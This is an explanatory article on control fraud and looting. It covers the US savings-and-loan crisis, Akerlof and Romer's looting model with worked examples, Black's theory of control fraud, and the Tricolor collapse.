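# Control fraud and looting: when executives use the firm itself as the weapon

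## The savings-and-loan crisis and two explanations of it

Control fraud is fraud in which the person who controls a seemingly legitimate organisation uses it to commit the crime. Looting, or bankruptcy for profit, is a related idea from economics, in which the owners of a firm take out more than it is worth and leave its creditors with the loss. Both ideas grew out of the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, when more than a thousand lenders failed and taxpayers paid most of the cost. The crisis began when a rise in interest rates ruined honestly run firms, and the two theories try to explain why it then got so much worse.

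### What a thrift did, and who bore its losses

A savings and loan association, or thrift, took deposits from the public and lent the money to people buying homes. In 1980 there were about 4,000 federally insured thrifts with $604 billion in assets, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, part of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's history of the period. Only a fifth of them had shareholders; the rest were mutuals, which belong to their members. The thrifts had their own regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which also ran the fund that insured their deposits.

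A firm's net worth is its assets minus its debts. A thrift with $100 million of mortgages that owes its depositors $95 million has a net worth of $5 million, and its owners bear the first $5 million of losses. Regulators set a minimum net worth, called the capital requirement, as a percentage of the thrift's size. The requirement also limits what owners can pay themselves, since a dividend must not take net worth below the minimum.

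Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. In *The Best Way to Rob a Bank is to Own One*, the former thrift regulator William Black gives the example of a company with $100 million in assets and $101 million in debts. If it closes today, the shareholders get nothing. If it stays open, makes a film and earns $70 million, they keep nearly all the gain, and if the film flops, the creditors absorb the loss. So the owners of an insolvent firm have good reason to keep it open and gamble.

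Ordinary lenders see this coming, and they ask for collateral or refuse to lend. Deposit insurance removes that check. Congress created it in 1933, after bank failures sent savers rushing to withdraw their money. The first limit was $2,500, and a study published by the FDIC (2000) lists six increases, the last in 1980, from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Savers below the limit get their money back even if the thrift fails, so they have no reason to ask how it lends. The insurance stops runs, but it also lets a thrift with no net worth keep borrowing from the public.

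### How the industry went under water

Thrifts made thirty-year mortgages at fixed rates, but their depositors could withdraw their money at any time. Bank Board rules prohibited adjustable-rate mortgages, which would have reduced the risk from rising interest rates. In 1979 the Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, set out to stop inflation and, in Black's account, doubled interest rates. Thrifts then had to pay more for deposits while their old mortgages kept earning the same fixed rates.

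The old mortgages were also worth less. The FDIC gives the example of a $100,000 loan at 8 percent, which a buyer might value at $80,000 once new loans pay more. The lender still owes depositors the $100,000 that funded the loan. In 1980, such gaps left the industry owing over $100 billion more than its assets would fetch, according to earlier studies cited by the economists Akerlof and Romer (1993) in *Looting*. Black puts the gap at $150 billion by mid-1982.

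Little of this appeared in the accounts at first because thrifts carried their mortgages at face value, and only 43 were insolvent on the books in 1980. As their income fell, thrifts lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. By the end of 1982, according to the FDIC, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent even by book value. The insurance fund held $6.3 billion. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, four times what the fund had.

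### The rules change

The government could let the fund fail, rescue it with tax money, or change the rules. Akerlof and Romer describe the first as unthinkable and the second as inconvenient, so the government changed the rules.

The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 and the Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 phased out the ceilings on the interest that thrifts could pay depositors and let thrifts hold a wider range of assets. Thrifts could now make commercial loans, hold junk bonds (high-interest debt with a high risk of default), and lend a property developer the whole appraised value of a project. Several states went further to keep thrifts from switching to federal charters. From January 1983, California let its state-chartered thrifts invest in real estate without limit. Economists had recommended much of this deregulation since the early 1970s, and thrifts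 that could hold only fixed-rate mortgages clearly had a problem. But the FDIC points out that the earlier recommendations also called for stronger supervision and deposit insurance reform, which Congress left out. Without rate ceilings, any thrift could attract insured deposits from across the country by offering higher rates than its competitors.

The Bank Board lowered the capital requirement from 5 percent to 4 in November 1980 and to 3 in January 1982. Akerlof and Romer give these as shares of assets; the FDIC specifies insured accounts, a smaller base that makes the rule even weaker. New thrifts had twenty years to reach the full level, so one in its first year needed only a twentieth of it, or 0.15 percent. Founders who put in $2 million could therefore support $1.3 billion of assets by the end of that year, with about $1.50 of their own at stake for every $1,000 invested. The Board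 also accepted land and other hard-to-value property in place of cash.

The Board also changed how thrifts measured their capital. Under its Regulatory Accounting Principles, a thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and carry the unrecognised part as an asset. The rules on goodwill mattered more. If a thrift took over a failed one with mortgages worth $80,000 and deposits of $100,000, it recorded the missing $20,000 as an intangible asset called goodwill, which the Board counted toward its capital. The Board raised the maximum period for writing off goodwill from ten years to forty. Goodwill on the industry's books rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion in December 1983, by which time it made up two-thirds of regulatory capital. Most of the capital meant to protect depositors from losses therefore represented losses that had already happened.

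The last part of the package was forbearance, the policy of leaving insolvent thrifts open until interest rates fell. The Board had no money to close them, and many officials believed the losses existed only on paper. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want closures to alarm the public. Forbearance had some logic, and the FDIC used it on mutual savings banks with better results. The national commission attributed the difference partly to the FDIC's tighter limits on growth and its more sparing use of accounting devices. The Board at first stopped dividends at thrifts it was propping up with paper capital, but Akerlof and Romer argue that its power to impose such limits faded as exceptions became normal.

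Supervision was weakest when thrifts were growing fastest. In 1984 the average Bank Board examiner earned $24,775, against $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and thrifts regularly hired away the good examiners. Examiners had learned to check whether a thrift obeyed the rules on home loans, which seldom went bad. Until 1987 they had no authority to grade a thrift's assets by the likelihood of repayment. The Board generally had five enforcement lawyers for the country.

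In April 1982 the Board also dropped its ownership limits for federally chartered thrifts with shareholders, a change that drew less notice than the laws. These thrifts had needed at least 400 shareholders, with no one holding more than 10 percent and no controlling group more than 25 percent. Now a single person could own one outright. The Board wanted to attract new capital, and it did. Regulators issued nearly 500 new charters between 1980 and 1986, many of them to people who had never run a bank, including property developers who could now own the lender that financed them. The industry's assets grew by 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985. According to the FDIC, more than a few of the new owners committed well-publicised frauds and many others were simply greedy, while Black puts the number of fraudulent owners in the hundreds.

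### The bill

Interest rates fell sharply in 1983, and many traditional thrifts returned to profit. Yet the insurance fund was insolvent by the end of 1986, so the old mortgages could not have been the whole problem. The FDIC thinks high-risk development loans, and the mortgages on the same properties, were most likely the main cause of the failures after 1982.

*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, by the FDIC economists Curry and Shibut, gives the best accounting of the total. Between 1986 and 1995 the government closed or sold off 1,043 thrifts with $519 billion in assets, at a cost of $152.9 billion. Taxpayers bore $123.8 billion of that and the thrift industry the rest. Figures near $500 billion include decades of interest on the money the government borrowed, which Curry and Shibut rightly reject as double counting. A buyer who takes a thirty-year loan for a $100,000 house may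 make over $300,000 in payments, but the price of the house is still $100,000. The $152.9 billion is about six times the commission's estimate for closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983, though that estimate was rough, since it assumed that debts exceeded assets by a tenth at every insolvent thrift.

### Two explanations

Economists already had an explanation called gambling for resurrection, in which a failing firm takes large risks in the hope of recovery and its creditors bear the loss if it fails. Black's film company is an example. Akerlof and Romer thought this could not account for how many of the failed thrifts had behaved. An owner who is gambling on recovery wants his loans to be repaid, so he checks his borrowers and keeps the paperwork. These thrifts did not verify what applicants told them, and some did not even require an application. Akerlof and Romer concluded that the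 owners were looting. When poor accounting, lax regulation or weak penalties let an owner take out more than the firm is worth, he makes more money by emptying it than by running it, and so he chooses bankruptcy. Their formal model makes this comparison exact. They chose the word "looting" because looters in a riot destroy far more than they carry off, and an owner with no stake in the firm's future will likewise make a ruinous loan to get a payment today. The argument depends on a creditor who keeps lending on bad terms. Here that creditor was the government, which can tax and so can persist in a mistake that would bankrupt a private lender. Akerlof and Romer do not try to explain why it persisted. They also assume that managers and owners want the same thing, which fits a thrift with one owner much better than one with hundreds.

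Black saw the same events as a regulator. He was the Bank Board's director of litigation during the crisis and then deputy director of the national commission. He later trained as a criminologist and wrote his dissertation on fraudulent thrifts in California. He set out his theory in an essay, *Control Fraud and Control Freaks* (2001), and then in a 2005 book, which defines a control fraud as a company whose criminal boss uses it as both "weapon and shield" while cheating other people. (He also uses the phrase for the person in charge and, elsewhere, for the crime, which is the easiest sense to work with.) The company is a weapon because people trust it with money, and a shield because its audited accounts and respectable business make the theft hard to see and harder to prosecute. Such a thrift typically reported false profits, and its chief executive then took his share through salary,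 bonuses and share options that looked like the rewards of success. Black calls some of these frauds opportunistic, where a person already looking for a chance to steal seeks out a firm to control, and others reactive, where a previously honest executive turns to fraud as the business fails. He argues that the industry's hidden insolvency, looser rules and thinner supervision together made a criminogenic environment, meaning one whose incentives are perverse enough to produce widespread crime.

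The two accounts support each other, though less than two independent findings would. Akerlof and Romer thank Black and the commission's executive director for corroborating evidence, and they credit Black with the point about missing loan documents. The theories also differ slightly in scope. Looting can be legal, and every payment is legal in the basic version of the economists' model, although they believed that most of the real opportunities were illegal. Control fraud always involves deceit, and it does not require a government guarantee, since a chief executive can also cheat private creditors and shareholders.

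Control fraud differs from embezzlement, though the two are easy to confuse. A cashier who steals from a bank has to get past its vaults, cameras and auditors, and the bank is simply the victim. *Big Money Crime*, a study of the thrift cases by the criminologists Calavita, Pontell and Tillman, opens with a remark from a congressional report about the machinery for guarding cash. The remark ends with the line that became Black's title: "The best way to rob a bank is to own one." An owner, or a chief executive with enough power, controls the safeguards that a cashier would have to get past.

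This kind of fraud also differs from the usual corporate crime. A manufacturer that fixes prices or skimps on safety breaks the law for the firm's benefit, and its shareholders profit at the expense of customers or workers. The thrift executives ruined their own institutions for personal gain, which is why Calavita and colleagues find the cases closer to organised crime. In a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *Control Fraud*, Black describes the company as both a perpetrator and a victim. The distinction is less clear in reactive cases, because an executive who starts to falsify the accounts of a failing firm may well believe that he is saving it. Black still counts these cases as control fraud. The executive continues to draw his pay while the firm's losses grow, and other people will have to cover them.

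## When emptying a firm pays better than running it

An owner who drains a failing firm has little of his own left to lose. Akerlof and Romer wanted to know when an owner would also drain a sound one. They compare V, what the firm is worth to its owner if he runs it honestly, with M, the most he can pay himself now. Suppose the government will lend the firm any amount, provided the owner takes out no more than M. If M is smaller than V, he still runs the firm as well as he can. If M is larger, he borrows enough to pay himself M and leaves the firm to default. From then on he has no reason to manage it well, because whatever it earns later will go to its creditors.

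This simplifies how thrifts worked. The government insured their deposits instead of lending to them directly, but the two are equivalent for this argument. The owner also pays himself through dividends, which the authors use as shorthand for the sweetheart deals that let owners take much more. Assuming a single owner-manager leaves out thrifts with many shareholders. The authors think managers at those thrifts passed up looting that would have made their shareholders richer because they wanted to keep their jobs and reputations.

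### The model in three periods

The full model follows a thrift through dates 0, 1 and 2, and everyone knows in advance what each investment will pay. In comments printed with Akerlof and Romer's paper, the economist Robert Hall explained that this certainty matters because Akerlof and Romer still found that deposit insurance can do harm. Economists had blamed that harm on gambling, which implied that insurance would be harmless if nothing were uncertain.

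At date 0 the owners put in W₀ and the thrift takes deposits L₀. It spends the total, A₀, on a set of assets A. The government requires W₀ to be at least a fraction c of A₀. The assets pay p₁ at date 1 and p₂ at date 2, and the thrift cannot sell them in between. Deposits earn interest at rate r₁ until date 1 and r₂ from date 1 to date 2.

At date 1 the thrift owes its depositors (1 + r₁)L₀. It uses the payment p₁ to reduce this debt, and it can pay its owners a dividend D₁ by taking in new deposits. Its debt is then

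(1 + r₁)L₀ − p₁ + D₁.

At date 2 the assets make their last payment, the thrift repays this debt with interest, and the owners keep anything left over.

Suppose first that the owners must cover all the thrift's debts out of their own pockets. The dividend at date 1 then does them no good. Each dollar of it adds a dollar to the thrift's debt, which costs them 1 + r₂ dollars at date 2, and that is worth exactly one dollar at date 1. Only the choice of assets matters. Measured in date 1 money, the most the thrift can be worth is

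V* = the maximum, over all permitted A, of p₁(A) + p₂(A)/(1 + r₂) − (1 + r₁)L₀.

This is simply what the assets pay minus what the thrift owes.

Now give the owners limited liability, insure the deposits, and cap the dividend at date 1 at M(A). The cap depends on the assets because regulators work it out from accounting values, which can be further from the truth for some assets than for others. The owners choose the assets and the two dividends to make the following sum as large as possible:

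D₁ + D₂/(1 + r₂).

D₁, the dividend at date 1, cannot exceed M(A). D₂, the dividend at date 2, cannot exceed what remains after the thrift has repaid its depositors. If the thrift cannot repay them in full, D₂ is zero rather than negative, because limited liability means the owners do not have to cover the shortfall.

Let V(A) be the thrift's value when it holds a set of assets A, and let M(A) be the largest first dividend the owners can take with those assets. If they take a first dividend smaller than V(A), they collect the rest at date 2 and end up with V(A) in total. If they take one larger than V(A), nothing remains at date 2 and they end up with only the first dividend. The most they can get from those assets is therefore the larger of V(A) and M(A). Across all permitted sets of assets, the most they can get is the larger of V* and M*, the highest values of V(A) and M(A).

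The paper's central proposition is that when M* is no greater than V*, the owners choose the assets that make the thrift worth most. When M* is greater, they choose the assets that allow the largest payout at date 1, take it, and default at date 2. Owners of a solvent thrift may therefore choose bankruptcy even though nothing has gone wrong. They will also accept an investment that loses money overall if it raises the payout.

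### A worked illustration

The figures in this example are invented, but the method is one of the paper's examples. A thrift has $100 million of assets, funded by $97 million of deposits and $3 million of its owner's money, which just meets a 3 percent capital requirement. The interest rate is 10 percent up to date 1 and 18.75 percent after it. The thrift buys a $100 million bond that pays 14 percent at dates 1 and 2 and returns the $100 million at date 2. The price is fair because an investor who reinvests the first payment has $130.6 million at date 2, the same as from earning 10 percent and then 18.75 percent on $100 million.

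At date 1 the thrift collects $14 million and owes its depositors $106.7 million. The bond will pay $114 million at date 2, which is worth $96 million at date 1. So the thrift is worth $3.3 million (14 + 96 − 106.7). That is the owner's $3 million plus 10 percent interest, as one would expect from a fair investment.

The accounts look better than this. Accounting rules let a thrift that planned to hold a bond to maturity carry it at its full price, so this one reports $100 million of assets instead of $96 million. After the first payment its deposits are $92.7 million, so its reported net worth is $7.3 million. It must keep $3 million of that, and the owner may take the other $4.3 million. This is $1 million more than the thrift is worth, so he takes it, and the thrift raises the money from new depositors, which brings its deposits back to $97 million. By date 2 they have grown to about $115.2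 million, while the bond pays $114 million. The insurer covers the gap, worth $1.0 million in date 1 money.

Here the owner's gain equals the insurer's loss, and the thrift's investment was a sensible one. The thrift could instead put the $100 million into a building project that also pays $14 million at date 1 but only $60 million at date 2. As long as it can carry the project at cost, its accounts at date 1 are the same as with the bond, and the owner still takes $4.3 million. The insurer now has to cover $97 million of deposits with an asset worth $50.5 million, so it loses about $46.5 million. The owner is $1 million better off than if he had been honest. The other $45.5 million is lost on a project that nobody should have built.

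| What the owner does (figures in $ million, date 1 money) | Owner receives | Insurer loses | Net loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the bond and runs the thrift honestly | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys the bond and takes the permitted payout | 4.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Buys the bad project and takes the permitted payout | 4.3 | 46.5 | 45.5 |

The owner has no reason to prefer the bond to the project. He would even choose a project that paid $15 million at date 1 and nothing afterwards, because his payout would rise to $5.3 million while the insurer bore the $97 million loss. The word "looting" refers to this disproportion between the owner's gain and the insurer's loss.

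With the bond, looting this thrift pays only if the capital requirement is smaller than the gap between the bond's rate and the first interest rate, here 4 percentage points. Under a 5 percent rule, the owner would have put in $5 million. The thrift would be worth $5.5 million and the permitted payout would be $4.5 million, so he would run it honestly. Under a 4 percent rule, both figures would be $4.4 million. The Bank Board's cuts from 5 percent to 3 would therefore have made looting this thrift more profitable than running it honestly. At the 0.15 percent required of a new thrift in its first year, an owner could turn $150,000 into about $4 million.

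Goodwill has the same effect without any special bond. A thrift that counts goodwill as capital can pay out its real net worth plus the goodwill, minus its required capital. If the goodwill exceeds the required capital, the thrift can pay out more than it is worth.

Akerlof and Romer did not think that thrifts had made much use of long bonds in this way. Loans to property developers offered more opportunities for false profit, and regulators found them much harder to value. The bond is a useful example because the remedy is simple. If regulators make the thrift value the bond at its market price, reported net worth at date 1 falls to $3.3 million and the permitted payout to about $0.4 million. The owner can collect the rest only at date 2, after depositors are paid, so he has a strong reason to keep the thrift sound.

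### Fraud and the risk of prosecution

So far every payment has been legal. Crime enters the model as F, the amount of fraud the owner commits. More fraud lets him take out more, so the payout becomes M(A, F). It also raises his expected legal cost, C(F), which depends on the chance that he loses in court, what losing would cost him, and how much he minds risk and disgrace. M* is now the largest value of M(A, F) − C(F), the most he can take after allowing for that cost. As before, he loots if M* is greater than V*. If M* is smaller, he commits no fraud, because he would only be stealing from a firm he owns.

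Now suppose regulators value the bond correctly, but the owner could take a further $5 million through a hidden deal. A conviction would cost him the equivalent of $10 million. If the chance of conviction is one in five, his expected cost is $2 million. Looting would then bring him about $3.4 million on average, slightly more than the $3.3 million he would get from honesty, so he loots. If the chance rises to three in ten, looting would bring him only about $2.4 million, so he stays honest. But an owner whose thrift is already worthless would still loot at those odds, because he can expect $2 million from the deal and nothing from honesty. Enforcement that protects a healthy industry may therefore fail badly when much of the industry is insolvent, as it was in 1982.

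A 1988 transaction illustrates what F can include. The Southmark Corporation owned San Jacinto Savings and Loan, a Houston thrift, and swapped a group of companies for property belonging to the thrift. Regulators had to approve the trade, and they relied on an investment bank's opinion that the companies were worth $140.6 million when they did so. By 1990 it was clear that the companies were worth less than nothing.

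In the discussion printed with Akerlof and Romer's paper, William Black explained why so many owners who could loot legally still broke the law. There is a limit to how large dividends and salaries can be, and large ones attract regulators' attention. Owners could also take more by keeping the thrift open as long as possible, which meant making further illegal loans to keep the old ones from defaulting. Hall thought that the legal methods alone would have yielded a few million dollars per thrift.

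In the extended model, regulators can lower the legal payout by making the accounts more truthful, and raise C(F) by making illegal payments easier to detect, prosecute and recover. Anything that leaves owners with more of their own money in the firm raises V*. The condition for an honest industry is that V* stays above M*, but during the 1980s the government lowered V* and raised M*.

### Looting and gambling for resurrection

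An owner who gambles for resurrection can also ruin a thrift, and from outside the result may look much like looting. Another invented example shows how his incentives differ from a looter's. Leaving interest aside, a thrift has $97 million of deposits and $100 million to lend. A safe loan would return the $100 million and leave the owner with $3 million. A risky loan has an even chance of returning $130 million or $50 million. It returns only $90 million on average, but the owner makes it because he gets $33 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of $16.5 million.

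This owner badly wants the loan to succeed. If checking the borrower raised the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent, his average gain would rise to $19.8 million, so he would pay for the check. He would also hold down his expenses, since he keeps every dollar he saves if the loan succeeds. He is indifferent only to how much the thrift loses if the loan fails, because the insurer bears that loss. A looter gains nothing from checking borrowers or holding down expenses, because he has taken his money at date 1 and prefers that the thrift go bankrupt.

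Black argues in *The Criminology of the "Sure Thing" Portrayed as "Risk"* that an executive who wants to report high profits quickly has to make bad loans at high interest rates, and that a lender cannot do this while checking its borrowers properly. The executive therefore dismantles the checks, and the worst borrowers come to him. In Black's view, it is then certain that the lender will report record profits, that its executives will soon become rich, and that it will suffer severe losses it recognises only years later. He thinks this certainty attracts executives, since making an honest living from large, risky loans is hard and often ends in failure. He acknowledges that the scheme is certain only financially, because the executive is still committing a crime. The economists' C(F) stands for that remaining risk.

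The economist Gregory Mankiw, who also commented on Akerlof and Romer's paper, pointed out that an owner who takes excessive risks would be prudent to loot as well, in case the gamble fails. With the risky loan above, a dollar that the owner takes from depositors to pay himself now comes out of his own winnings only if the loan succeeds. At even odds, that dollar costs him fifty cents on average. Because an owner may do both, it is hard to tell from a failed thrift's behaviour which motive was primary, and Mankiw doubted that it was looting.

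Boyd and Hakenes (2014), in *Looting and risk shifting in banking crises*, later modelled a bank that can increase the risk of its assets, convert some of them to its manager's personal benefit, or do both. In their model, penalties on looting reduce both looting and risk-taking. Capital requirements are less reliable, because they may increase looting and, in extreme cases, even risk-taking. In the illustration above, by contrast, a higher capital requirement made the owner honest. The results probably differ because that owner supplied all the capital himself, while Boyd and Hakenes's bank also has outside shareholders, whose money a looting manager can take along with the creditors'.

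### Whether looting needs a government guarantee

Looters need someone to lend them money, and Akerlof and Romer doubt that private lenders would do so for long, because people do not repeatedly lend on terms that let the borrower exploit them. If private lending continues, something must be protecting the lender, such as the borrower's reputation, collateral, or a contract that limits what the firm may do. A government is the exception because it can tax, so they conclude that looting is most common where a government guarantees a firm's debts. Their examples of guaranteed obligations include insurance policies, company pensions, student loans and almost everything that a large bank owes.

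Their example from life insurance shows that an owner may need to hide very little. Coastal States Life, in Georgia, put almost all its money into complicated mortgage securities that regulators did not know how to value. The securities fell sharply in price, but the company stayed open another two years because its owner claimed to have broken no rules. In its few years of operation, it gave $15.5 million in contracts to a marketing business he owned. Hall called this one of the cleanest examples of looting in the paper.

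Lenders may also rely on a guarantee that no government has promised. In June 1979 Chile fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar, although its wages and prices were still rising fast. A bank could then borrow dollars at a low interest rate, lend pesos at a higher one, and report the difference as profit, but the higher rate was compensation for an expected fall in the peso. The scheme depends on foreign lenders who charge too little for the risk because they trust the government to take over the banks' debts. Chile's financial system collapsed in 1982, and the government did end up responsible for much of the foreign debt. Chile is a less complete case of looting than the thrifts because, as Hall noted, the banks' owners had taken little for themselves beyond cheap loans to their own companies.

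Mankiw drew the radical conclusion from the paper that the government should stop insuring deposits. Savers who wanted safety could hold funds that invested only in Treasury bills, and finance companies that raised money from private investors could make the long-term loans. Chris Sims, another economist in the discussion, replied that such funds would be safe only if somebody enforced restrictions on what they held. Romer added that the proposal did nothing about insurance, pensions and student loans. Private investors in the finance companies also might not guard against looting as well as the theory predicts. The argument assumes that lenders know, or soon learn, what terms they are lending on, but a lender with false information may wrongly believe that its collateral protects it.

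### The collapse of Tricolor

Tricolor Holdings was roughly the kind of finance company that Mankiw had in mind. It sold used cars in the American Southwest and lent its customers the money to buy them. Many of these customers were immigrants with no credit history. The Reynolds Center's *No credit, no problem* (2026) describes how Tricolor funded the lending. The company first borrowed from banks and investment firms through warehouse credit lines, which are short-term loans secured by the customers' car loans. It then bundled the car loans into bonds for investors. By 2025 it had about 65 dealerships and more than 60,000 loans outstanding. It filed for liquidation on 10 September 2025 with $1 billion of debt.

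Tricolor's lenders held collateral, one of the protections that Akerlof and Romer would expect. Prosecutors allege that executives got around this protection by falsifying data about the car loans and pledging the same loans to more than one lender. According to Justice Department figures reported in The Western Journal's *Former Tricolor CEO Pleads Not Guilty to Alleged $800 Million Plot* (2026), the company had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but held only about $1.4 billion. JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Fifth Third each reported losses of at least $100 million, according to Finance News Network's *Former Tricolor COO Pleads Guilty Amidst Collapse*. In August 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued three former executives over the bonds, alleging that investors are still owed about $945 million, according to Pape's *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud*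 (2026).

Tricolor's former chief operating officer, finance chief and finance director have pleaded guilty to fraud charges and are cooperating with prosecutors. The founder and former chief executive, Daniel Chu, has pleaded not guilty, and the claim that he led the scheme remains an allegation. National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026) sets out the eight counts against him. The lead count is orchestrating a continuing financial crimes enterprise, an offence Congress created in response to the savings-and-loan crisis, which carries at least ten years in prison. The judge refused to dismiss that count in August 2026, according to Law360's *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*. In November the judge excluded some of the evidence that investigators had taken from Chu's communications and admitted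 the rest, according to Cameron's *Ex-Tricolor CEO Gets Partial Win Over Device Searches* (2026). The trial is set for 25 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Federal Judge Grants Evidentiary Hearing on Motion to Suppress* (2026).

The guilty pleas alone show that executives can defraud private lenders who hold collateral and have no government guarantee. Collateral protects a lender only if the lender checks that it exists and that nobody else has a claim to it. Prosecutors say Chu was secretly recorded on a call in August 2025 saying there would be a problem if a lender's auditor asked to see the records on screen. Tricolor may not be an isolated case. First Brands, a car-parts supplier, also went bankrupt in 2025 after allegations that it had pledged the same collateral more than once, and prosecutors have charged its founder under the same statute.

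The timing fits Akerlof and Romer's account better. Reports of possible fraud surfaced in August 2025, and Tricolor was in liquidation the following month, whereas forbearance had kept insolvent thrifts open for years. Without a guarantee, a firm can keep borrowing only while its lenders believe what it tells them. That may still be a long time, since prosecutors say Tricolor misled its lenders for years.

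Tricolor may not really test the theory, because banks lent much of the money, and deposit insurance may make banks less careful about whom they lend to. But the banks took these losses themselves, and no deposit insurer had to pay, so their shareholders had good reason to want better checks. Selling the loans on as bonds may also have weakened the banks' caution. Investors sued the three banks for missing "giant red flags" while marketing Tricolor's debt, though a federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026.

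It is harder to say whether anyone looted Tricolor in the economists' sense. According to the Reynolds Center's account of the indictment, Chu and his chief operating officer misrepresented the collateral so that the company could keep growing while its loans got worse. Executives who hoped to rescue a failing firm might do the same. Whether this was looting depends on how much the people in control took out of the company, and a jury could convict Chu of deceiving the lenders without deciding that question.

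## How false profits are made and turned into money

An owner who wants to take out more than his thrift is worth needs accounts that overstate its profits or its net worth. The long bond in the earlier example allowed an overstatement of only a few percentage points a year, and a regulator could have corrected the accounts by looking up the bond's price. Property development allowed larger overstatements, because nobody can look up the price of a half-finished building.

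### A loan that pays its own interest

Thrifts financed such projects with acquisition, development and construction loans. In the most extreme form that Akerlof and Romer describe, the developer puts in no money of his own. The loan pays for the land, the construction, a fee of 2 to 4 percent to the developer, a fee of about 2.5 percent to the thrift for arranging the loan, and the interest for the first several years. If the developer defaults, the thrift can take the project but cannot pursue his other property.

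Suppose a thrift lends $20 million on these terms at 14 percent and pays its depositors 10 percent. Under a 3 percent capital requirement, the owner puts in $600,000 and the depositors $19.4 million.

| Where the loan goes | $ million |
|---|---|
| Land | 4.0 |
| Construction | 9.3 |
| Developer's fee (3 percent) | 0.6 |
| Thrift's fee (2.5 percent) | 0.5 |
| Two years of interest | 5.6 |

The thrift pays out only $13.9 million and holds back the other $6.1 million to pay itself. In the first year it books its fee and $2.8 million of interest as income, pays depositors $1.94 million, and reports a profit of $1.36 million, more than twice what the owner put in. In the second year it reports another $860,000 of profit. The developer has still paid nothing, and the building may have no tenants.

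When the money for interest runs out, the developer defaults. If the owner has taken the reported profits as dividends, he has received $2.22 million on his $600,000 investment. If the project turns out to be worth $6 million, the insurer loses $13.4 million.

Proper accounting would have required the thrift to set money aside against this loss, but accounting practice in Texas let thrifts book both the fee and the interest as profit even when the developer had contributed nothing. The Garn–St Germain Act also let them count the interest and the developer's fee as part of the project's value, which made it easy to lend the whole cost.

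An honest developer would refuse such a deal because a large default would damage his reputation and make it hard to borrow again. The thrift's owner therefore looks for someone unscrupulous, preferably with little building experience. This person collects his fee and several years of salary at no risk, and will agree to almost any interest rate because a higher rate only makes the loan larger. The high rate and his inexperience make a default almost certain. Some of the buildings finished in Texas were so bad that they were bulldozed.

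An examiner who suspects the loan has little evidence against it. The thrift has already set aside the money for the interest payments, so the borrower cannot miss one. If the examiner questions the project's value, the owner can produce a valuation from a cooperative appraiser. The thrift, or another thrift involved in the scheme, can also lend a second developer the money to buy the project at a price that gives the first developer a profit. The sale price then appears to support the appraisal.

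### Profits from taking over an insolvent thrift

Goodwill could also produce false income. In an example from Akerlof and Romer, a failing thrift has mortgages with a face value of $4 billion and a market value of $3 billion, and it owes depositors $3.8 billion. Another thrift takes it over for nothing. The buyer records $3 billion of mortgages, $3.8 billion of deposits and $800 million of goodwill to cover the difference. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the buyer pays $80 million a year on the $800 million of deposits not backed by mortgages, so no one running a thrift for its long-term value would accept the deal.

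The accounting rules turned this cost into a profit by letting the buyer spread the discount and the goodwill over different periods. Homeowners eventually repay their mortgages at face value, so the buyer can report the $1 billion discount as income over the average life of the loans, which is about seven years because people repay when they sell their houses. That comes to $143 million a year. The buyer must also write off the goodwill as a cost, but can spread it over forty years, at $20 million a year. The $143 million of income, less the $20 million and the $80 million, leaves an extra $43 million that the owners can pay themselves each year. After seven years the income from the discount stops and reported profits fall, but by then the owners have presumably gone.

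Under the Board's earlier ten-year limit, the buyer would have written off $80 million of goodwill a year, and the takeover would have reduced reported profits by $17 million a year.

The $43 million is probably too high, however, because the example counts one gain twice. A buyer who pays $3 billion for these mortgages earns interest and also gains when homeowners repay in full, and a 10 percent market return includes both. The $80 million cost therefore already allows for that gain, which the example adds again as the $143 million. Without the double counting, the takeover would reduce reported profits even under the forty-year rule, though they would still be $60 million a year higher than under the ten-year rule. In either case, the buyer's true net worth has fallen by $800 million while its reported net worth has not changed, so its owners have much less reason to look after the firm.

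Thrifts booked $15 billion of goodwill in 1982 alone. They could also raise their reported net worth without a takeover by revaluing some assets that had risen in price while still recording others at original cost, even though their prices had fallen.

### Empire Savings and the price of land

Examiners first saw the full development-loan scheme at Empire Savings and Loan in Mesquite, Texas. A group of developers and thrift owners repeatedly sold land to one another, each time at a higher price. Because the plots were similar, a friendly appraiser could use these sales as evidence of each plot's value. Empire then lent against the inflated values.

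According to the Fifth Circuit (1994), the federal appeals court that reviewed the criminal case, Spencer Blain became Empire's chairman and chief executive in early 1982 and personally approved every loan it made for these deals. He also traded in the land. The court traced one plot from a company belonging to the promoter James Toler, through a second company, to Blain. Another went from a different Toler company to a third firm, then to Toler himself, then to a joint venture between Toler and his fellow promoter David Faulkner, and finally to Blain. A man named Sinclair, who found investors for the scheme, testified that he could not get loans when he tried to do deals without Faulkner and Toler, which suggests that access to credit depended on who brought the deal, regardless of the project's merits.

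Regulations limited how much a thrift could lend to one borrower, so Empire needed a constant supply of new borrowers. It eventually paid finder's fees to anyone who brought in another "developer". According to Akerlof and Romer, the recruit needed only a financial statement clean enough to satisfy the examiners. Developers could also buy shares in a thrift with overvalued land, which counted as capital. The same inflated price could be used to justify a loan and to create the capital that allowed the thrift to lend more.

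In the appeals court's opinion, Judge Reavley (1994) described how condominium projects along I-30 in the Dallas area used up the funds of several thrifts. Prosecutors had convicted Blain, Toler, Faulkner and Arthur Formann, and a federal judge had ordered jail terms and forfeitures, according to the FDIC's *Federal Judge Orders Jail Terms, Forfeitures by Individuals Convicted* (1992). The appeals court reversed the convictions on a few counts.

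### Black's four-part recipe

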